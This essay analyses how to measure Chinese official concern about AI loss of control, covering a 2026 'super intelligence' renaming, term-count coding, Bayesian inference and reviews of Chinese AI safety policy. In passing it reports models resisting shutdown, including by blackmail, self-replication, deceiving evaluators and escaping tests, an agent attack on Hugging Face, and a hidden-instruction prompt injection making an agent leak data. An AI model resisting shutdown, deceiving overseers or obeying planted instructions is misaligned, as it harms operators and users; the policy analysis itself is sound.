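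An executive order followed, which the Bulgarian newspaper Standart dates to 29 September in *Доналд Тръмп обяви война!* (2026). The Indian newspaper Jansatta, in *ट्रंप ने AI को दिया नया नाम ‘सुपर इंटेलिजेंस’* (2026), explains that the order applies to federal correspondence, websites and reports, but not to older documents. For now, "super intelligence" in American government documents has the legal definition that American law already gave "artificial intelligence".

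Researchers had used "superintelligence" differently since the 1990s. In 1998 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, as the Greek site Reporter.gr recalled in *Ο Τραμπ αλλάζει όνομα και στην τεχνολογία* (2026). According to Tom's Guide, nobody had demonstrated such a system when Trump spoke.

Xi Jinping was in Washington that week. The White House said afterwards that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", as the Hong Kong outlet HK01 reported in *美國使用｢超級智能｣代替｢人工智能｣* (2026). Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like the name. But in China's list of outcomes, which Xinhua published, the name of the dialogue the two sides agreed to set up was 中美人工智能对话 (Zhong-Mei rengong zhineng duihua), "China–US AI dialogue".

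A journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about the difference on 26 September. The spokesperson replied that China attaches importance to the American position and respects the American 提法 (tifa, "set phrase"), according to the full reply republished by Phoenix News in *美方用“超级智能”代替“人工智能”，外交部回应* (2026). The spokesperson used 人工智能 three times and never used 超级智能. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* noted that China had neither confirmed nor denied Trump's account of Xi's opinion.

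This exchange is the best available test of whether the central government uses 超级智能 in its own voice, because the question practically invited the spokesperson to use it. The 15th Five-Year Plan's sentence on exploring future AI also goes no further than general AI, and TC260 described a sudden "leap" in intelligence in 2025 without calling the result superintelligence. These few central texts cannot prove that Beijing never uses the word.

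### Why the series breaks

The term 超级智能 appears once in the ministry's question and answer, in the journalist's question, where it refers to AI under its American name. Tencent News carried the exchange as *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026), and *Qiushi*'s website reposted it the next day. Phoenix also carried it and added the term to its headline. The visible text of these three pages has four hits, all from one question. The code behind Tencent's page has three more, one in a list of keywords and two in copies of the article's description, so careless web scraping would inflate the count further.

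An analyst tracking 超级智能 on *Qiushi*'s website would therefore record a use by the Party's theory journal, even though the Foreign Ministry had avoided the word and nobody in the exchange was discussing superhuman AI.

Ordinary news reports add many more hits. *Lianhe Zaobao*'s account of the United Nations speech, *特朗普：美国政府将正式把人工智能更名“超级智能”* (2026), has five, including the headline, and its report on Beijing's reply, *中国外交部：尊重美方“超级智能”提法* (2026), has five more. All ten are about the renaming. So the number of hits could jump from 22 September because of American policy news, even if nobody in China had changed their mind about superintelligence.

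Keeping only articles that also mention loss of control (失控) would not solve the problem. *Lianhe Zaobao*'s report on the speech would pass that filter because it says the risk of AI 失控 had alarmed people around the world, but its five uses of 超级智能 refer to a new name for AI.

The English versions vary too. Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) has "super intelligence" as two words, while Global Times, reporting the same reply, has "superintelligence" as one. Searching only for the one-word form will therefore miss some reports on the renaming. Chinese has no such spacing difference, but the word itself varies by region. HK01's *特朗普勒令AI改名「超級智能」* (2026), published in October, uses 超級智能, while 世界新聞網's *矽谷大咖紛紛配合川普 AI改名SI…太平洋恐在劫難逃*, from a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, uses the Taiwanese form 超級智慧.

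Some later uses are hard to classify even after reading them. World Journal, which published that second article, reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called for an "emergency brake" on AI in a post on 10 October and repeatedly referred to the technology as super intelligence. He may have had very advanced systems in mind, or been following Trump, who had just said that the White House regarded people who kept the old name as enemies. In either case, a Chinese summary of Nadella's post could look like a warning about superintelligence.

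### Repairing the count

The most reliable fix is to code each hit by meaning. Coders can use Bostrom's definition as a clear standard for AI beyond human ability. They can also test a sentence by replacing 超级智能 with 人工智能. If its meaning stays the same, as it does in reports on the executive order, the hit belongs in a separate category for renamed AI. Cases like Nadella's should be coded as "unclear".

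Journalists have had to make the same distinction for their readers. When Meta's chief AI officer wrote that superintelligence was arriving, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* specified that he meant self-improving AI far beyond the best human minds and was not using Trump's new name for AI. When a report doesn't explain which meaning is intended, working it out requires more context and sometimes the original statement.

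Coders should record the writer's stance separately from the meaning. Fang and Yu both mean AI beyond human ability, so coding by meaning alone would put them in the same category even though their stances differ.

The analyst should also exclude quoted titles and proper names, such as the names of American agreements or companies that contain "Super Intelligence" or "SI". A list of these names is better than a rule that drops everything in quotation marks, because Chinese writers also put quotation marks around unfamiliar ideas they are discussing seriously. The published results should include the number of exclusions so that readers can see how much they affect the counts.

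The analyst should report both the raw series and the series for AI beyond human ability, with 22 September marked on the chart. If there are too many hits to read, the analyst can estimate precision for each period from a random sample of hits on each side of that date. Suppose a newspaper goes from 40 hits a month to 200, while precision falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The raw count rises fivefold, but the estimated number of relevant hits rises only from 36 to 40, or 11%.

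The term 超级人工智能 provides a rough cross-check because the usual Chinese translations of Trump's term omit 人工 ("artificial"). If use of 超级智能 rises sharply while use of 超级人工智能 stays level, the renaming is a likely cause. The check becomes less useful over time because writers may switch to 超级人工智能 or ASI to avoid confusion when they mean machines more capable than people.

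## Whether more mentions mean more concern about catastrophe

Chinese texts may mention loss of control (失控) more often than a year earlier, even after an analyst excludes references to Trump's new name for AI, reposted articles and reports about stray warehouse robots. One possible reason is that officials and experts have become more afraid of a catastrophe. Writers may also have been repeating a leader's phrase, as many did after Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026. At least four other causes could produce the same rise.

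### Other causes of a rise

Each cause should leave a pattern that greater concern alone would not:

| Possible cause | Pattern to expect |
|---|---|
| Borrowed foreign vocabulary | New mentions follow foreign papers and incidents, cite foreign sources, and come without Chinese tests or countermeasures |
| Diplomacy | Mentions rise faster in international speeches and English versions than in domestic documents, especially before summits |
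| Spread of AI agents | Mentions rise as more people use agents, and appear beside data leaks and excessive permissions |
| Longer documents | The raw count rises but the rate does not, and unrelated terms become more numerous too |

*人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026) borrows evidence from foreign research on models resisting shutdown. This "blue book" on AI safety governance comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. It reports that OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 of 100 tests, and that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 used blackmail to avoid a shutdown in 84% of trials. For hallucination, where a model makes things up, it cites CAICT's own tests, which found rates above 10% for language models and above 30% for models that also handle images or sound.

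Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, covered the report in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. He noticed that the report cites a German cybersecurity centre and Stanford's AI Index, and concluded that Chinese experts follow foreign debates closely. Following those debates doesn't rule out concern, since people have to learn about a danger before they can worry about it.

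Chinese experiments are harder to explain as borrowing, because the researchers had to spend their own time and computing power on them. Shanghai AI Lab tested 21 models in situations that might prompt them to copy themselves, such as a cut in their computing resources. According to AI Safety in China, more than half showed a tendency towards uncontrolled self-replication. The researchers may still have chosen the subject because it was fashionable abroad.

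Diplomatic texts need particular care because "human control" can refer to weapons. In September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu told the United Nations Security Council that AI should remain under human control at all times, but the dangers he named were autonomous weapons and terrorist misuse. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) includes a statement in which a Chinese leader calls for preventing both risks beyond human control and "autonomous machine killing". A coder should not assume that these speakers mean AI that resists its operators.

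A single passage can also have several causes. Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a national security think tank, warned in an interview that people could lose control of advanced, self-learning AI. She cited the UN secretary-general's comparison of the danger with pandemics, and criticised American technology policy at length. She was clearly warning about loss of control, but she was also borrowing a foreign comparison and making a diplomatic argument.

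The spread of AI agents is probably the most important alternative explanation for 2026. In February, Chinese authorities began warning about OpenClaw, an AI agent program that was spreading quickly in China. In March, the national computer emergency response centre described how hidden instructions on a web page could make OpenClaw leak data. WeChat users forwarded a *People's Daily* report on that warning more than 100,000 times, according to AI Safety in China.

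In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official listed 行为失控 ("behaviour going out of control") after privacy leaks and unauthorised actions, and attributed all three to agents' autonomy and extensive permissions. A commentary on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩？*, gave faulty automated trades, badly scheduled equipment and leaked data as examples of what could go wrong with agents. These problems would be serious for a business but not catastrophic.

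Even if agents explain the increase in mentions, authors may still be concerned about catastrophe, because the AI systems that attacked Hugging Face in July were agents. The harm an author describes is a better guide to that concern than the word "agent".

Document length is the easiest cause of an increase in mentions to check, because dividing the number of mentions by length corrects for it. But the resulting rate can still rise if the longer document, such as a 90-page report on agents, is about a riskier subject than the rest of the corpus.

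### How far a rise should change someone's mind

These other causes make a rise weaker evidence than it first appears. Suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that official concern has grown. The analyst estimates that mentions would rise with probability 0.8 if concern had grown, and with probability 0.5 if it had not. Both figures are invented. After seeing a rise, the analyst should calculate:

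P(concern grew, given a rise) = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.62

The estimate moves only from 50% to about 62%, because a rise in mentions was fairly likely whether or not concern had grown. An analyst who started at 20% would reach 29%.

Several rises in mentions are stronger evidence than one if they are independent. Three such rises, each with the same probabilities, would take the estimate from 50% to 80%. But if three newspapers used the phrase more because Xi had used it, the second and third rises would add almost no evidence to the first.

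The analyst would learn more from an action that unconcerned officials would rarely take. Suppose concerned officials have a 30% chance of delaying a major product for fear of losing control of it, and unconcerned officials have a 3% chance. Observing one such delay would raise the estimated probability that officials are concerned from 50% to 91%. A delay is much less likely than a rise in mentions, but it is far better evidence because an unconcerned government has little reason to delay a major product.

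In 2023, Chinese companies held back chatbots for months while the internet regulator finished its rules on generative AI, according to a Reuters report in The Standard (2026). Those rules mainly covered prohibited and politically sensitive content. A similar delay over the risk of AI escaping its operators' control would be persuasive evidence of concern about catastrophe.

### What state bodies did

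Five official or state-affiliated projects show how words about loss of control compare with priorities:

| Project | Date | Legal force | Wording on loss of control | Main direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TC260's emergency-response guide | 22 September 2025 | Recommended practice | None | Ordinary security |
| CAICT's AI safety report | 24 November 2025 | None | "Medium-low priority" for loss of control linked to AGI | Acknowledges catastrophe but puts present risks first |
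| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark 2.0 | 10 February 2026 | None | Loss of control is a category of "frontier safety" | Catastrophe, in its new tests |
| Policy on AI agents | 8 May 2026 | Policy guidance from three central agencies | "Operational loss of control" is a security risk | Mostly ordinary reliability |
| National standard for agent safety | Drafting under way by September 2026 | Mandatory once in force | No published wording in Reuters' report | Uncertain |

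In its November report, the think tank CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology involved, so its priority ratings don't measure severity alone. It gave AI self-awareness and loss of control a medium-low priority because it considered them very severe but unlikely in the near term, and the technology immature. It gave data leaks from chatbots in some industries a medium priority because they were common, even though they did less harm.

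CAICT did not dismiss the danger. Concordia AI reported that the think tank also recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation. If CAICT's staff later decided that loss of control was more likely, the risk should rise in priority even if they thought it no more severe. The attack on Hugging Face eight months later gave them a reason to reconsider how likely it was.

CAICT's testing is consistent with its ranking. The think tank tested 15 open-source coding models and found that people without expertise could get working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. It had therefore measured an existing danger, whereas for loss of control it mainly recommended preparation.

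TC260's emergency-response guide is stronger evidence that loss of control is a low priority. The committee released it a week after the 2025 edition of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which made preventing loss of control a governing principle. In the guide, TC260 divided incidents into harmful content, data security failures and cyberattacks, and graded them on four levels of severity. Its example for the most severe level was large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security.

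TC260's September 2025 guide prepares companies for familiar kinds of incidents. It briefly mentions AI-driven cyberattacks but not loss of control. A company could still use parts of it if a model began copying itself, because the recommended responses include suspending a service and alerting regulators. AI Safety in China argued that these procedures could later help with more extreme risks.

The new CAICT benchmark relates more directly to catastrophe. Version 2.0 adds tests for self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. But some of these subjects were already in the original version, from April 2024. ChinAI had noted that it covered "appeal for power" and "inclination for anti-humanity". The results CAICT published in 2025 were narrower, covering hallucinations and the security of coding models.

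The tests announced for the first half of 2026 also covered only part of the new benchmark. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026) described assessments of coding models, smartphones and agents, for which companies could register. Published results for loss of control, especially if they named the companies, would be better evidence that it is a priority than its inclusion in a list of categories.

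The May 2026 policy on agents has more authority than anything from CAICT, but probably less force than the word "rules" suggests. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) called the document "implementation guidelines". Trivium China's *CAC, NDRC, and MIIT lay the groundwork for agent regulation* (2026) described it as high-level opinions that prepare for a regulatory framework.

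Reuters reported that the policy requires developers to get better at discovering, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. In the Chinese text, which the newsletter Sinocism published with a translation, the same four verbs appear in a sentence about developing security tools, in a chapter on building up the industry. That sentence refers to 非合规行为 (fei hegui xingwei), "non-compliant behaviour", and does not name a responsible party, a deadline or a penalty.

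Reuters also reported that, under the policy, users should know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final say. Like the ability to block an agent, this would help both when a program books the wrong flight and when one refuses an order. The government also wanted people to use many more agents, and the regulator's official linked the policy to the "AI+" adoption target for 2027.

The mandatory standard could become the best evidence of the five. Companies would have to follow it, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI told Reuters that it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its contents will matter more than its title. A requirement to test whether agents resist being shut down, for example, would be much clearer evidence of concern than another mention of 失控. TC260's spring 2026 report on agents hints at what Chinese standards writers have in mind. Concordia AI found that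 the report mainly covers data leaks, unauthorised use of tools and cascading failures, but also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

The Chinese texts with the most explicit language about catastrophe generally have the least legal force. In October 2025, China added an article on AI to its Cybersecurity Law that calls for better risk monitoring but does not single out particular AI dangers or create new duties for developers. Legal scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a law that would require developers to guard against catastrophic crises caused by loss of control. But in April 2026, state media published two articles opposing a comprehensive AI law, one of them on the grounds that conditions were not ripe.

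### The dispute over Chinese views of safety

Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie analyst who later co-wrote the study of TC260's framework, used research papers, public statements and official documents, rather than term counts, to argue that concern was growing (Sheehan 2024, *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*). He argued that it had begun among leading scientists and was gaining some influence over policy.

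Sheehan gave special weight to the Third Plenum's call in July 2024 for a system to oversee AI safety. Because 安全 (anquan) can mean safety or security, he looked at where the Party had put the sentence. It was in the national security section, in a passage on public safety that also covered food, drugs and biological threats. The Party had dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. He inferred that the sentence referred to large-scale threats to public safety, though he could not tell which ones.

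Sheehan also acknowledged other explanations. For example, China may have signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI risk, to keep its place in global negotiations. Not all the scientists saw the danger as urgent, either. In a 2021 paper, Gao Wen warned that a self-improving general AI would be catastrophic without countermeasures, but by 2024 he was describing such AI as a distant possibility. Like CAICT, he could regard the danger as very severe without treating it as urgent.

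As a future test, Sheehan advised readers to watch whether China created or strengthened bodies focused on frontier AI safety, particularly a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. In February 2025, China launched the China AI Safety and Development Association, which describes itself as such a counterpart, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Sheehan and Singer updated the argument that October and reported growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. In March 2026, TC260 set up a separate AI safety working group.

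Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued in 2025 that Western researchers, including Sheehan, were too ready to believe that Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety were converging. He examined standards that the internet regulator had released that March, which list 31 main safety risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". They require developers to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it at least monthly.

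A body involved in the standards helped write sample questions in which efforts to preserve Uyghur culture count as a possible threat to national unity. Colville asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes. Two gave stock answers about the government's work and named no programmes. He also found that 10 of the 17 companies that had signed a Chinese AI safety pledge had contributed to the standards.

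This is a strong objection to counting 安全, or to treating every Chinese promise of "AI safety" as a promise to prevent catastrophe. It is weaker against Sheehan's reading of the plenum, because he had already used the surrounding text to resolve part of the ambiguity. It also has little bearing on passages about AI that copies itself or refuses to shut down. But Colville has the better evidence on priorities, because a company must meet the content standards before it can legally launch a chatbot in China, while registering for CAICT's tests is voluntary.

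The Asia Society Policy Institute published a similar judgement in August 2026, although its contributors disagreed. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin wrote that Chinese regulators still focused mainly on information security and political content. He found that AI companies generally treated safety as a matter of compliance, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. He based this partly on conversations around the July conference in Shanghai, including with people close to the regulators.

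Paul Triolo attended the same conference and thought the old focus on public safety and social stability was beginning to change. He described Xi's remarks on AI safety as groundbreaking and saw a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies working on evaluation. He and Graylin could both be right, because Graylin was mostly describing regulators and companies, while Triolo was mostly describing researchers and safety institutes. Triolo also found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could legally demand access to companies' models before release. By Sheehan's test, China had created the institutions but had not clearly given them much power.

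### What changed between September and November 2026

Two texts from that autumn supported Sheehan's claim about the direction of change. The 2026 edition of TC260's framework described models that deceive evaluators, and in November the Party journal *Qiushi* warned of a threat to human survival. Worries about political content don't easily explain either text. But the texts show what their writers recognised as a danger, and Sheehan's institutional test requires more than words. The mandatory agent standard would come closer to meeting that test.

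Colville's argument also gained support in September, when State Security Minister Chen Yixin still counted threats to Party rule among AI's dangers. *Qiushi*'s warning didn't replace this older view of security, since Fu Xiaoqiang warned about deepfakes and manipulation ten days later.

Graylin had described the internet regulator's field as mainly concerned with content. That assessment needs the most revision, at least for what regulators say. On 1 September, Wang Lihong, a senior official at the regulator, called for particular vigilance about frontier models that escape test environments, get around safety limits and attack real systems. One statement soon after the Hugging Face attack doesn't prove a lasting change in priorities, and the rules companies had to satisfy were still those on content. Triolo's phrase "beginning to change" fits the autumn better than Graylin's description.

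Officials could take the risk more seriously without wanting to slow AI development. On 14 September, the day TC260 published its new framework, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson dismissed American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). The reporters concluded that Beijing recognised the threat but put catching up with the United States first.

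The same report complicates Graylin's view of the companies. Tang Jie, co-founder of Z.AI, told employees in July that the company would spend two years concentrating on AI that can improve itself. He also promised to invest in "extreme safety governance", including billions of dollars for research on how AI makes decisions. If the company spends that money, it will do far more than compliance would require, but it also plans to build the kind of system that many people fear.

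### When silence is evidence

Writers can worry about catastrophe without using a particular term. CAICT's blue book, like TC260's framework, mostly describes the danger in other words. A hand count finds 失控 only once in the blue book, in a list of problems that includes failures of value alignment. The term doesn't appear in the passages on refusing shutdown, blackmail and evading tests, or in the conclusion, which says it is very uncertain whether AI beyond human intelligence would act in line with humanity's core interests. The conclusion places such AI in the distant future, so a description of catastrophe need not imply urgency.

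Documents sometimes leave out a subject because they have another purpose. In November 2025, the Chinese government published a white paper on arms control that mentioned the combined risks of AI and chemicals, but not those of AI and biological or nuclear weapons. Concordia AI suggested that officials may have wanted to draw attention to a recent workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had co-hosted. Other Chinese government bodies had already discussed the biological and nuclear risks.

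CAICT's November report does not discuss chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks from AI, although the think tank's president, Yu Xiaohui, had spoken publicly about their importance. An analyst who read only the report could conclude that CAICT's leadership had overlooked these risks.

Analysts can also miss the relevant text. Ding concluded that CAICT's safety benchmark was shrinking because he had seen its results on hallucination but not its detailed tests of coding models. He corrected the mistake in March 2026, though the published tests were still narrower than the original benchmark.

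The absence of a term is stronger evidence against concern when a concerned author would have been likely to use it. In the invented example, mentions would have a 20% chance of not rising if concern had grown and a 50% chance if it had not. Seeing no rise would therefore lower the estimated probability that concern had grown from 50% to 29%, a larger change than a rise would cause. But suppose the analyst searched farming notices, where a concerned official would mention loss of control 2% of the time and an unconcerned one 1%. Finding no mention would leave the estimate at almost exactly 50%.

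TC260's emergency-response guide is much closer to the first case, because its purpose is to classify AI incidents and rank their severity. The omission of loss of control is reasonable evidence that the committee did not consider it an immediate operational priority. It doesn't show that the committee was unaware of the danger or indifferent to it, since the committee had warned about it only a week earlier.
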